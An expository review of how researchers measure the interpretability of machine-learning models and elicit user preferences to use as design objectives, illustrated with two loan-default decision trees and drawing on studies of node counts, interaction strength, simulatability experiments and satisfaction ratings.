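# Eliciting User Preferences About Model Interpretability and Turning Them into Design Objectives

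## What does it mean to make users' views of interpretability an objective?

A predictive model is a procedure, fitted to past data, that uses facts about a new case to make a prediction. A bank's model might use an applicant's income and payment history to predict whether they will repay a loan or default. Developers usually choose between models by accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. A model that classifies 80 of 100 past loans correctly has an accuracy of 80%. But the people who build these models, work with them or are affected by the resulting decisions often want to understand the models too. How well people can understand a model is usually called its interpretability.

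Researchers can measure a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with outcomes, but the loan records don't show whether a person could follow the model. Most researchers therefore pick something countable, usually the model's size, and keep it small. A few instead ask users which models they can follow, or which they would rather have, and fit a score to the answers. The score then becomes a design objective, a quantity that the training or selection procedure has to maximise, minimise or keep within a limit.

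### Two trees for one loan

Suppose the bank tests two decision trees on the same 100 past loans, and each predicts 80 of the outcomes correctly. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. For example, a tree might predict default if the borrower missed a payment last year and has an income below $40,000.

The shorter tree has seven nodes (boxes in the flowchart), of which three are questions and four are predictions. The first question is about missed payments. Applicants who missed one in the past year go on to the question about income, and everyone else goes on to a question about loan size, with a cut-off at $25,000. The tree therefore uses three features, which are the facts a model takes as inputs.

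The longer tree uses only two features, income and the number of missed payments, but it uses each more than once, with different cut-offs. The first question is whether income is below $30,000. If it is, the tree predicts default for anyone who has missed a payment, and people who have missed none get a second income question, with a cut-off of $15,000. If it isn't, people with more than two missed payments get an income question with a cut-off of $80,000, and the tree predicts that the rest will repay. The tree has eleven nodes in total, made up of five questions and six predictions.

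The shorter tree is more interpretable if we count nodes, but the longer one is if we count features. Both counts are proxies, quantities computed from the model that stand in for human judgments of interpretability. Counting the steps for a single applicant may not separate the trees. A person who earns $50,000, has missed no payments and wants $10,000 reaches "will repay" after two questions in either tree. The choice of proxy matters in practice, since Lage, Ross and colleagues found in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) that the best model by one proxy can rank far down the list by another. Their study also included people in the optimisation process.

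Some comparisons need no judgment. A third tree with the same accuracy, eleven nodes and three features would be worse than the seven-node tree, which also uses three features but has fewer nodes. Removing every model that is worse in this way leaves the Pareto front, the set of models for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. The seven-node tree and the two-feature tree are both on the front, so choosing between them requires someone to decide whether nodes or features matter more.

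The example is invented but the situation is ordinary. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present an algorithm that collects nearly all the near-best trees for a dataset, a collection that researchers call a Rashomon set. They rank a tree *t* by

Obj(*t*) = γ × (number of leaves) + (number of errors),

where the leaves are the boxes that hold predictions, and a lower value is better. On Heloc, a dataset about home-equity credit, they found 8,955 trees within 1% of the best value. The count varies enormously between datasets. Two of them yielded a single tree each, so that users would have had nothing to choose from, and another yielded almost 57 million. The γ in the formula is the price of a leaf in errors. In the Heloc run it came to seven or eight, so an extra leaf had to prevent about that many mistakes to earn its place. A view about interpretability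 is already at work there, and it belongs to whoever set γ.

Counting features also misses the form in which a model is presented. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) takes a loan-default formula that multiplies seven quantities, each raised to a power such as 1.92 or −1.77, and rewrites it in simpler forms. One is a scorecard that assigns 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points to seven conditions and flags a default at 11 points out of 17. Another is a tally that flags anyone who meets at least six of the seven conditions. All the versions use the same seven features, so they have the same feature count. The tally is surely the easiest to apply in one's head, but it is also a different model. For example, the scorecard flags a borrower who meets every condition except two of the one-point ones, since they score 15, but the tally does not, since they meet only five conditions.

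The people who might decide what counts as interpretable want different things. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses a loan application to distinguish the staff who deal with customers, the senior employees who set the lending rules, the applicant, and the regulator who may later investigate. The applicant wants to know what to change to get a lower risk score. The lender may fear that an applicant who understands the system that well will game it. If so, the tree that applicants find clearest could be the one the bank is least willing to show them. Job titles are also an incomplete guide to what people need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises schemes that infer people's needs from their role, or rank them from novice to expert, because these leave out what people know from experience.

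European law gives the applicant some right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), in *Automated credit assessment*, held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. A bank that polled only its own analysts would therefore leave out the applicants, whose understanding was the court's concern.

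### What the word covers

Disputes like the one over the two trees are partly about what "interpretable" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the term. His reading of the literature suggested that the term covered several different ideas rather than one shared but unstated definition, and he sorted these ideas into transparency and post-hoc explanation.

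Transparency concerns how the model works. A model is interpretable in this sense if a person can read and follow its workings, as they could with either loan tree given a printout and a few minutes. Lipton divides transparency into three dimensions. Simulatability is how well a person can work out the model's output for a given input by hand, as with the $50,000 applicant above. For trees, this depends on both the total number of nodes and the length of the path from the first question to a prediction. The total can grow much faster than the path, so a large tree may be hopeless to take in as a whole but still quick to use on one case. Decomposability means that each part can be understood by itself, which is true of "income below $30,000" but not of "component 4 above 0.7". The third dimension covers properties of the training algorithm, such as whether it provably converges, which interest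 developers more than loan applicants. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies its candidate models by these three dimensions, and caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Lipton argued that no family of models inherently has these properties. A deep enough decision tree or a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Parts that look simple can also mislead. For example, in a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy.

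A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of a model's output, produced after training, for a model that is too complex to read. "With $5,000 more income you would have got the loan" is an example, and the Court of Justice suggested that information of this kind could be appropriate. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading. He compared this to admissions officers who attribute discriminatory decisions to "leadership". The risk applies to any attempt to optimise for what users like. It is smaller for a model like the loan trees, because people read the same model that computes the prediction, but they can still misread it or like it for bad reasons.

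*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the capacity to make a system understandable to people, so researchers eventually have to test claims about it with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers tended to declare a class of models interpretable because they knew it when they saw it, and then to optimise within that class. This gives them no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples, and the bank faces a form of the same problem.

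Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy has three levels of evaluation. An application-grounded test puts real users on the real task. For example, loan officers might work through applications with one of the trees while the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. A human-grounded test simplifies the task so that lay participants can stand in for experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. A functionally-grounded test uses a proxy, such as the number of nodes, instead of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They also distrust size as a universal proxy, suggesting that domain experts may prefer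 a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know.

Both papers trace the demand for interpretability to formal objectives that leave something out. A bank may want fair lending but be unable to write down everything that fairness requires, so it wants a person to inspect the model. This makes it difficult to turn interpretability into an objective, because an interpretability score is also a formal objective and will leave things out too. This is not a reason to avoid building one, since counting nodes leaves out even more, but a high score cannot replace inspection by a person.

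### From answers to an objective, and back to people

The method has four steps: ask users, fit a score to what they say or do, use the score in training or selection, and test the resulting models on people. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, carried out the first three. They collected 334 responses to an online quiz about mathematical formulas. Respondents answered questions about a formula's output or how it behaves as one variable changes, and rated their confidence. The researchers fitted a linear score to the share of correct answers multiplied by confidence. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, with prediction error as one objective and the score as the other. The search returned a Pareto front of formulas, ranging from accurate but hard to read to less accurate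 but easier to read.

A survey of users' views may reach the wrong people or ask a question whose answer means little. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among the studies that did involve people, many evaluations only asked whether something was explainable, yes or no, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Many also recruited college students to evaluate tools meant for doctors or pilots. Answers can also be too noisy to use, which is why Lage and colleagues stopped using crowd workers after a pilot. Liking a model is also different from understanding it. Virgolin and colleagues avoided confusing the two by giving people a quiz with right answers, but this measured only what people could work out, not what they would choose.

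Fitting a score to users' answers loses information. In the formula study, the researchers merged formulas with the same four counts and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which reduced 2,672 answers to 73 data points. The fitted score explained about half of the variation in held-out points. The researchers had too few respondents to fit separate scores by expertise, so they averaged novices and experts together. Such an average may match no one's view. If half the bank's staff strongly prefer the seven-node tree and half strongly prefer the two-feature tree, the fitted score will rate the trees equal.

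Gaps in the score matter more once a search optimizes it, because the search can favor models that the score overrates. If the bank rewards a low node count and allows compound questions, the search can put "income below $30,000 and more than two missed payments" into one node, which lowers the count without making the model easier to read. A search can also produce models unlike any the respondents saw. The formulas in Virgolin and colleagues' quiz were at most four levels deep and contained no exponentials or logarithms, but their search allowed both, in formulas of up to 100 nodes. The score counts a logarithm, like a sine, as one more non-arithmetic operation. That may be about right, but the survey provides no evidence on it. Someone must also decide how many correct predictions to give up for a more readable model, which a readability score alone can't settle.

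Researchers most often leave out the test on people. Virgolin and colleagues inspected their formulas themselves and judged them arguably more interpretable than those from a search that minimised size, but no new participants tried to use them. This omission is typical. Suh and colleagues identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found human evaluations in 128, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms for testing with people, but they estimate that even a tenfold undercount would raise it only to 7%. The bank could test its trees on people with a fairly modest experiment. It could give each loan officer one of the two trees, along with past applications whose outcomes the bank already knows, and count how many of the tree's mistakes the officers catch.

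## How is interpretability measured?

To make interpretability an objective, the bank needs a numerical score for how interpretable each tree is. It can count the tree's parts, check how the predictions respond when the inputs change, test how well people can use the tree, or ask people what they think of it.

### Counting parts

The simplest counts for a decision tree are its number of nodes and its depth, which is the number of questions on the longest route to a prediction. Depth describes the worst case. The mean path length describes the average one:

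mean path length = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*xᵢ*),

where *n* is the number of applicants and ℓ(*xᵢ*) is the number of questions on applicant *i*'s route. Researchers also count features, either in the whole tree or along each route. A linear model has no nodes, since it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The usual count there is the number of non-zero coefficients, because a feature with a weight of zero drops out of the sum.

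Mean path length depends on the applicants as well as the tree. Suppose that 50% of the bank's applicants have missed no payments, 25% have missed one or two, and 25% have missed more. 20% earn less than $15,000, 40% less than $30,000, 50% less than $40,000, and 80% less than $80,000. Half want to borrow more than $25,000, and missed payments, income and loan size are unrelated. In the two-feature tree, 65% of these applicants reach a prediction after two questions and the rest need three, so the mean path length is 2.35.

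| Count | Seven-node tree | Two-feature tree | Simpler tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 7 | 11 | Seven-node |
| Depth | 2 | 3 | Seven-node |
| Mean path length | 2 | 2.35 | Seven-node |
| Features per path | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Features in the whole tree | 3 | 2 | Two-feature |

Lage and colleagues used all of these counts except depth to compare trees in 2018. The seven-node tree does better on most of the counts, but this is weak evidence in its favour. Nodes, depth and path length all measure roughly the same thing, so the bank could change which tree does better on most counts just by adding another way of counting features.

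The counts also leave out what the questions mean. If an applicant with a clean record earns $60,000 and wants to borrow $30,000, the seven-node tree asks about loan size and predicts default. If the same applicant had missed a payment, the tree would ask about income instead and predict repayment. A loan officer would surely object to a rule under which missing a payment can get someone a loan. But every count in the table would stay the same if the bank corrected the rule by swapping predictions, or made the tree unreadable by renaming its features "component 1" to "component 3".

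Researchers count the parts of post-hoc explanations too. One popular method, Shapley values, divides a prediction among the features, so that each feature *j* gets a positive or negative contribution φ*ⱼ*. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measure how concentrated such an explanation is with the ratio

Σ|φ*ⱼ*| / √(Σφ*ⱼ*²).

The ratio is 1 if a single feature gets all the credit and 2 if four features share it equally, so it works like a feature count that gives minor features less weight. Across 3,735 case reviews, 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, said whether each explanation was clear or confusing. The ratio and the other standard metrics predicted these answers poorly.

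### Measuring how the predictions behave

Node counts can't compare a tree with a linear model or a neural network. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, propose three measures that need only the model's predictions and therefore apply to any model. They start by splitting the prediction into parts:

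*f*(*x*) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ) + interactions.

Here *f*₀ is the average prediction. Each *fⱼ* is a main effect, a curve showing how the prediction changes on average as feature *j* changes. To estimate it, the researcher divides the feature's range into short intervals, changes the feature's value from one end of the interval to the other for the cases in each interval, averages the resulting changes in prediction, and adds up these averages along the range. The remainder consists of interactions, which arise when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

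To count the features a model uses, the researcher takes a sample of cases for each feature and replaces that feature's value with a different one from the data. If any prediction changes, the feature counts as used. Small samples can miss a feature that matters only in one small part of a tree. On decision trees for Boston house prices, the count was off by 0.28 features on average with samples of 10 cases, but exact with samples of 500.

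Interaction strength is the share of the variation in the predictions that the main effects fail to reproduce:

IAS = Σ(*f*(*xᵢ*) − *f*main(*xᵢ*))² / Σ(*f*(*xᵢ*) − *f*₀)²,

where *f*main is the average prediction plus all the main effects. A value of 0 means that each feature's effect is the same whatever the other features are. This is always true of a generalized additive model (GAM), which simply adds up one curve per feature.

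The interaction strength of the seven-node tree can be calculated by hand, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. The tree predicts default for half of the applicants described above, so *f*₀ is 0.5. Having an income below $40,000 raises the average prediction from 0.25 to 0.75, and so does wanting to borrow more than $25,000. Missing a payment leaves the average unchanged, because it only determines which of the other two facts matters. Adding the main effects to *f*₀ therefore gives 1 for applicants with both a low income and a large loan, and 0 for applicants with neither, which match the tree's predictions. For the other half of applicants, the sum is 0.5 but the tree predicts either 0 or 1, a squared error of 0.25. The average squared error across all applicants is therefore 0.125. Always guessing *f*₀ would give an average squared error of 0.25, so the interaction strength is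 0.125/0.25, or 0.5.

The same calculation gives about 0.27 for the two-feature tree, if its income questions favour higher earners. By this measure, the tree with more nodes is simpler. The seven-node tree rates as more complex because it treats missed payments oddly, which none of the counts captured. A plot of the main effect of missed payments would be a flat line, suggesting that they don't matter, even though they decide the outcome for half of the applicants. Molnar and colleagues designed their measures to detect this kind of problem, since a plot of average effects becomes less reliable as interactions get stronger.

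Their remaining measure, main effect complexity, is roughly how many numbers it takes to describe a curve. The procedure approximates the curve with straight segments, adding more until they capture 95% of its variation or reach a set maximum, and then computes

number of segments + number of non-zero slopes − 1.

A straight line or a single step scores 1, and a V shape scores 3. The model's overall score is an average over the features, with more weight given to features with larger effects.

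These measures can distinguish models that are equally accurate. On a dataset about abalone, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the same error as a support vector machine, another model that is hard to read directly. But the random forest had an interaction strength of 0.30 and a main effect complexity of 1.7, compared with 0.12 and 1.0 for the support vector machine. Molnar and colleagues suggest preferring the support vector machine, because a single number can describe each of its main effects. scikit-explain's *Feature Interactions* documents a package that computes interaction strength and main effect complexity.

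Low scores don't guarantee that a person can read the model, however. On data about superconductors, a linear regression had no interactions and the lowest possible main effect complexity, but it used 81 features. A model can also be easy to read despite a high score. Anyone can follow the seven-node tree, but its 0.5 is higher than the values for all the random forests that Molnar and colleagues tested on other data, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.30. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that short trees can score badly, because the measures disregard a model's structure. A neural network that made exactly the same predictions as the tree would get the same scores.

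### Testing readers

A simulatability test gives people a model and a case and asks them to work out the model's output. The researcher can record the share of correct answers, the time people take, or both. A verification question supplies an output and asks whether it is consistent with the model. A counterfactual question changes one input and asks whether the output would change, such as whether a loan applicant would still get the loan if they had missed another payment.

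In their 2018 study, Lage and colleagues turned response times into a score for a model *M* on a case *x*:

score(*x*, *M*) = max(0, *T*max − *T*(*x*, *M*)),

where *T*(*x*, *M*) is the average time people need to work out the output and *T*max is a cap. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes 20 seconds to simulate scores 40. The model's overall score is the average over a sample of cases.

A score like this favours trivial models. The fastest tree to simulate has a single node that predicts "will repay" for everyone. Lage and colleagues considered only models above a set accuracy, but this excludes the trivial model only if its accuracy is below the threshold. If 80 of the bank's 100 past loans were repaid, the one-node tree would be 80% accurate, the same as the two real trees. A related problem arises with neural networks, which are too complex to simulate directly, so the method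 fits a small tree that imitates the network near each case, and people simulate that tree instead. If the network gives nearly the same answer for all similar cases, there is nothing to fit, and the method assigns the top score without a human test.

Response time is more informative for comparing kinds of model complexity. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed the practice questions and showed no sign of distraction. Participants read decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules described what aliens like to eat in one version and which medicines they need in another, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their complexity, varying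 the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each output (2 or 5), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how often an input condition recurred (2 to 5 times). A new concept is a condition built from simpler ones and sometimes given a name, such as "windy" for "coughing or checking the news". Each participant answered simulation, verification and counterfactual questions.

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) described a similar, earlier experiment that used only verification questions and analysed data from 452 of 600 recruits. The table gives the estimated extra seconds that people who answered correctly took for each addition. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

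| Addition | Narayanan and colleagues, 2018 | Lage and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One output term | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| One repetition of a condition | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |

Adding new concepts burdened participants the most in both experiments. In 2019, lines and output terms had statistically reliable effects in only one of the two versions, and repetition had none in either. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of decision sets have concentrated on reducing overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition, and suggest they pay more attention to length and new concepts.

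The way the rules presented a concept also affected how quickly people answered. In a 2019 study, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the full condition each time than when they defined a name for it and then used the name. The researchers had expected the opposite. If the same is true of loan rules, a bank that defines "strained borrower" once and then uses the term would have a tidier document, but people would take longer to answer questions about it.

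Using these figures as weights in an objective would be risky, though. By the 2019 estimates, a new concept adds as much time as five or six lines, but by the 2018 estimates it adds only about as much as one and a half to two. The later experiments pooled three kinds of question, which may explain some of the difference. Both sets of experiments also excluded people who failed the practice questions, so the figures describe readers who could already do the task.

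None of the additions reliably affected accuracy in 2019. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably slowed down instead of making mistakes, and readers with a deadline might not have that option. In the experiments that varied length, though, the odds of a correct answer were four to five times lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions. A loan officer who can reliably read off a tree's decision may therefore give an applicant wrong advice about how to change it. The 2018 results on accuracy were mixed. In one version, people made slightly more mistakes as the rules got longer but slightly fewer as the number of new concepts grew, perhaps because the harder rules made them concentrate.

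### Asking for ratings

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. After each question, Lage and colleagues asked participants how hard the rules had been to use, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Each extra line added about 0.05 points to the rating, each output term 0.12, and each new concept 0.18 to 0.25. The ratings largely followed the response times. But participants earned the same however long they took, so they may have rated slower rules as harder because those rules lowered their hourly pay.

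Researchers who want a standard questionnaire can use the one in Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. It has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and averaging the ratings gives a satisfaction score. The statements cover whether the person understands the explanation and whether it:

- is satisfying
- has enough detail
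- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful for their goals
- shows how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust it

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, so the scale is meant to measure an impression. They list several tests of actual understanding separately, including prediction tasks, and recommend using more than one because the results may not agree. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), an expanded account, treats satisfaction as one of six things to measure. The other five are the quality of the explanation as judged in advance, users' mental models, curiosity, trust, and the joint performance of person and system.

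The scale is popular, but the evidence that it works is limited. Its items are consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of agreement between items, is 0.86 out of a maximum of 1), but that doesn't show that they measure the quality of an explanation. To check this, the researchers had eight volunteers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers also dropped a ninth item, about irrelevant details, because many people had found it confusing. It was the only item for which agreement indicated a worse explanation, so someone who agrees with every item is now recorded as fully satisfied.

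Asking people to rate more qualities may add little information. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) examines ratings of 30 scenarios for feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness, complexity and overall satisfaction. Most of the ratings rose and fell together, as they would if people formed one general impression and reported it several times. Complexity did not follow this pattern. Participants rated it from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), and the scenarios they found most satisfying were close to 0. An objective that always favours the smaller model would not account for this preference for moderate complexity.

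People can also be satisfied with a system whose explanations are empty. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security. During practice, a third of them got useful explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments. Another third got explanations with no new information, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest got none. On the test that followed, the average error was 2.5 years with useful explanations, 3.1 with empty ones and 2.9 with none. Yet the two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the system, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

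In that experiment, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and more likely to say that the explanations had helped. Shymanski and colleagues infer that people were partly rating their own performance. A high rating for a tree from the bank's loan officers may similarly reflect an easy batch of applications.

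A large portion of the literature evaluates explanations by asking users about their satisfaction, in questionnaires and interviews, according to a 2022 review by Lopes and colleagues, cited by Shymanski and colleagues. Lopes and colleagues considered such answers more useful from experts than from lay people. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) sorts the measures in its field into closed questions, open questions and observations of behaviour. A single quality, such as trust, can be measured in all three ways. Some studies asked participants to state their level of trust in a model, others asked an open question about whether they trusted AI, and another estimated trust from how people's behaviour changed over time as the system made errors. Two studies that both report high trust may therefore have measured different things. Paterakis,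 Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, conclude that there is still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability.

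## Which models do people find interpretable?

Designers who keep a model small to make it interpretable assume that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Pazzani, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2000 that no study had shown this. In several studies since then, people usually did better with smaller models when they had to use them, but didn't reliably find them more convincing.

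### Following a model

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey on decision trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. The researchers chose animals because everyone knows the subject. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. The 69 respondents were data-mining experts, students and other IT specialists, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. Respondents classified animals, worked out what would have to change to put an animal in a different class, checked statements against a tree, and looked for unusual members of a class, such as flightless birds. They also rated 11 trees from "very easy" to "very difficult" to comprehend and compared trees in pairs.

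More than 90% of respondents found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10. Across the 11 rated trees, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, compared with 0.88 for the number of nodes and 0.57 for depth. This strongly supports using the number of leaves to measure comprehensibility, at least among small trees. But respondents rated how easy the trees were to use and did not have to say whether they believed them. One option on the rating scale, for example, described a tree that the respondent could use after a single reading, remember easily and explain to someone else without looking at it.

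Tree size mattered less when people needed only part of the tree. Piltaver and colleagues recorded the "question depth", the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer. In the classification task, they compared shallower and deeper questions about trees with the same number of leaves and the same number of branches at each split. People took significantly longer over the deeper questions in 13 of 18 comparisons, and rated them harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question wasn't trivial. A loan officer who looks up one applicant at a time should therefore care mostly about path length, while a regulator who reads the whole tree should care more about the number of leaves.

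To take account of this, the researchers proposed a score that adds up the paths to all the leaves:

score = Σ *wₗ* × (sum of the branching factors on the path to leaf *l*).

The branching factor is the number of possible answers to a question, and *wₗ* is a weight that the designer chooses. For example, the designer could give more weight to leaves that predict default if those decisions most need explaining. When each leaf's weight was its share of the cases, the score had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings. Both of the bank's trees use only yes-or-no questions, so each tree's score is twice its mean path length, which gives 4 for the seven-node tree and 4.7 for the two-feature tree. The seven-node tree also has fewer leaves. If the bank only wants its staff to be able to follow the tree, the seven-node tree is probably the better choice.

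The form of a model matters as well as its size. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and their outcomes in a grid, with binary trees and two kinds of rules. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were fastest, most accurate and most confident with the tables, and voted them the easiest to use. A table can take up more room than an equivalent tree, so a designer who compares formats by size might reject the one people handle best. The students also made more mistakes, took longer and felt less confident as models got larger, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the study.

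Some ways of shrinking a model may even make it harder to follow. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, consider a model that checks whether an odd number of five conditions hold. Written as a flat list, it needs 16 rules. Three helper concepts, each defined in terms of the one before, cut this to 8. For *r* conditions, the number of rules falls from 2^(*r*−1) to 2(*r*−1). They argue that the shorter version is much easier to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, found that new concepts were the heaviest burden in the experiments with aliens' food and medicines, which gives some reason to doubt this. But they varied concepts and length in separate experiments, so their results don't show how many rules a new concept must save to be worth defining.

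### Believing a model

The seven-node tree is easy to follow, but a loan officer would still object that it can approve an applicant because they missed a payment. Fürnkranz and colleagues separate these reactions. They call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. They place *justifiability* between the two, and it depends on how many constraints from the user's prior knowledge the model violates. A model that predicts that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but not justifiable.

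A rule can be unconvincing even if it contradicts nothing the reader knows. In earlier work on the quality of life in cities, people gave high ratings to the rule that cities which have hosted the Summer Olympics are good to live in, and low ratings to a rule that required at least one record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations. Anyone could apply either rule, and both might well hold in the data.

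To test whether people find shorter rules more plausible, Fürnkranz and colleagues paid crowd workers in the US, the UK and Canada seven cents per judgment to compare pairs of rules. In one pair, the first rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its gills, stalk, ring and spores, while the second used only its odour. The rules in most pairs were about equally accurate and covered about the same number of cases, but the workers did not see these figures. The researchers chose topics that people would understand but not know well enough to tell reliably which rules were true. Workers answered on a five-point scale, with a strong preference for one rule at each end. In the table, a positive correlation (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

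| Topic | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation between length and preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

The correlations for cities and mushrooms were statistically significant and the other two were not. People did not prefer shorter rules on any of the topics. The evidence that they prefer longer ones is weaker, because the largest effect comes from only ten pairs of rules, and a few odd pairs could have produced much of it.

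Doctors have also objected to short models. Lavrač (1999) reports in a review of data mining in medicine that physicians frequently dislike decision trees that an algorithm has pruned heavily to make them more general. They felt that these trees used too few facts and described patients too poorly to support reliable decisions. This remark is based on experience, not an experiment, and it doesn't show that doctors want the longest possible trees. In an earlier study by Kononenko (1993), which Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a display from another kind of model that weighted every fact about the patient and sorted the facts into those for and against the diagnosis.

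Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare pairs of trees and rule sets, some about labour agreements and others about prescribing contact lenses. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the 100 students (50 according to Piltaver and colleagues) found larger models more comprehensible for labour agreements and smaller ones more comprehensible for lenses. Piltaver and colleagues cite the study as evidence that complexity reduces understanding, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable.

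Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that the students knew more about labour agreements, so the extra steps and facts helped them. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the respondents in the animal survey all knew the subject and still preferred the smaller tree. The wording of the question may account for some of the difference, since students could take "more understandable" to mean either "easier to use" or "makes more sense to me".

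### Why longer can seem better

A short rule can be enough to make a prediction without describing much. "It has a trunk" picks out an elephant among animals but leaves out that elephants are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the short kind of rule discriminative and the fuller kind characteristic, following a distinction from the 1980s. The doctors who complained that pruned trees describe patients too poorly seem to have wanted characteristic rules. A doctor checking whether a diagnosis fits the patient can use facts that the algorithm can drop without losing accuracy.

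A longer rule is also more likely to include something the reader considers important. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked other crowd workers how relevant each condition was by itself, and compared the answers with the earlier preferences. Except for rules about traffic accidents, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition scored higher, with a correlation of 0.31 for cities. One strong condition seemed to be enough to make a rule appealing. In other research, people who received weak evidence of a suspect's guilt became *less* inclined to believe the suspect was guilty, so a designer who adds marginal facts to a rule could make it less convincing.

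People might also favour conditions because they recognise them. The researchers tested this by estimating how well known each condition was from links between Wikipedia pages, but found no clear relationship with people's preferences. This is weak evidence against the idea, since the links may not reflect what crowd workers recognise.

A further possibility is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more probable than one of them alone. In a famous experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% of participants chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

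P(feminist and bank teller) ≤ P(bank teller).

The added detail fits what people expect of Linda, so the description feels more probable. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that extra conditions may make a rule more plausible in a similar way.

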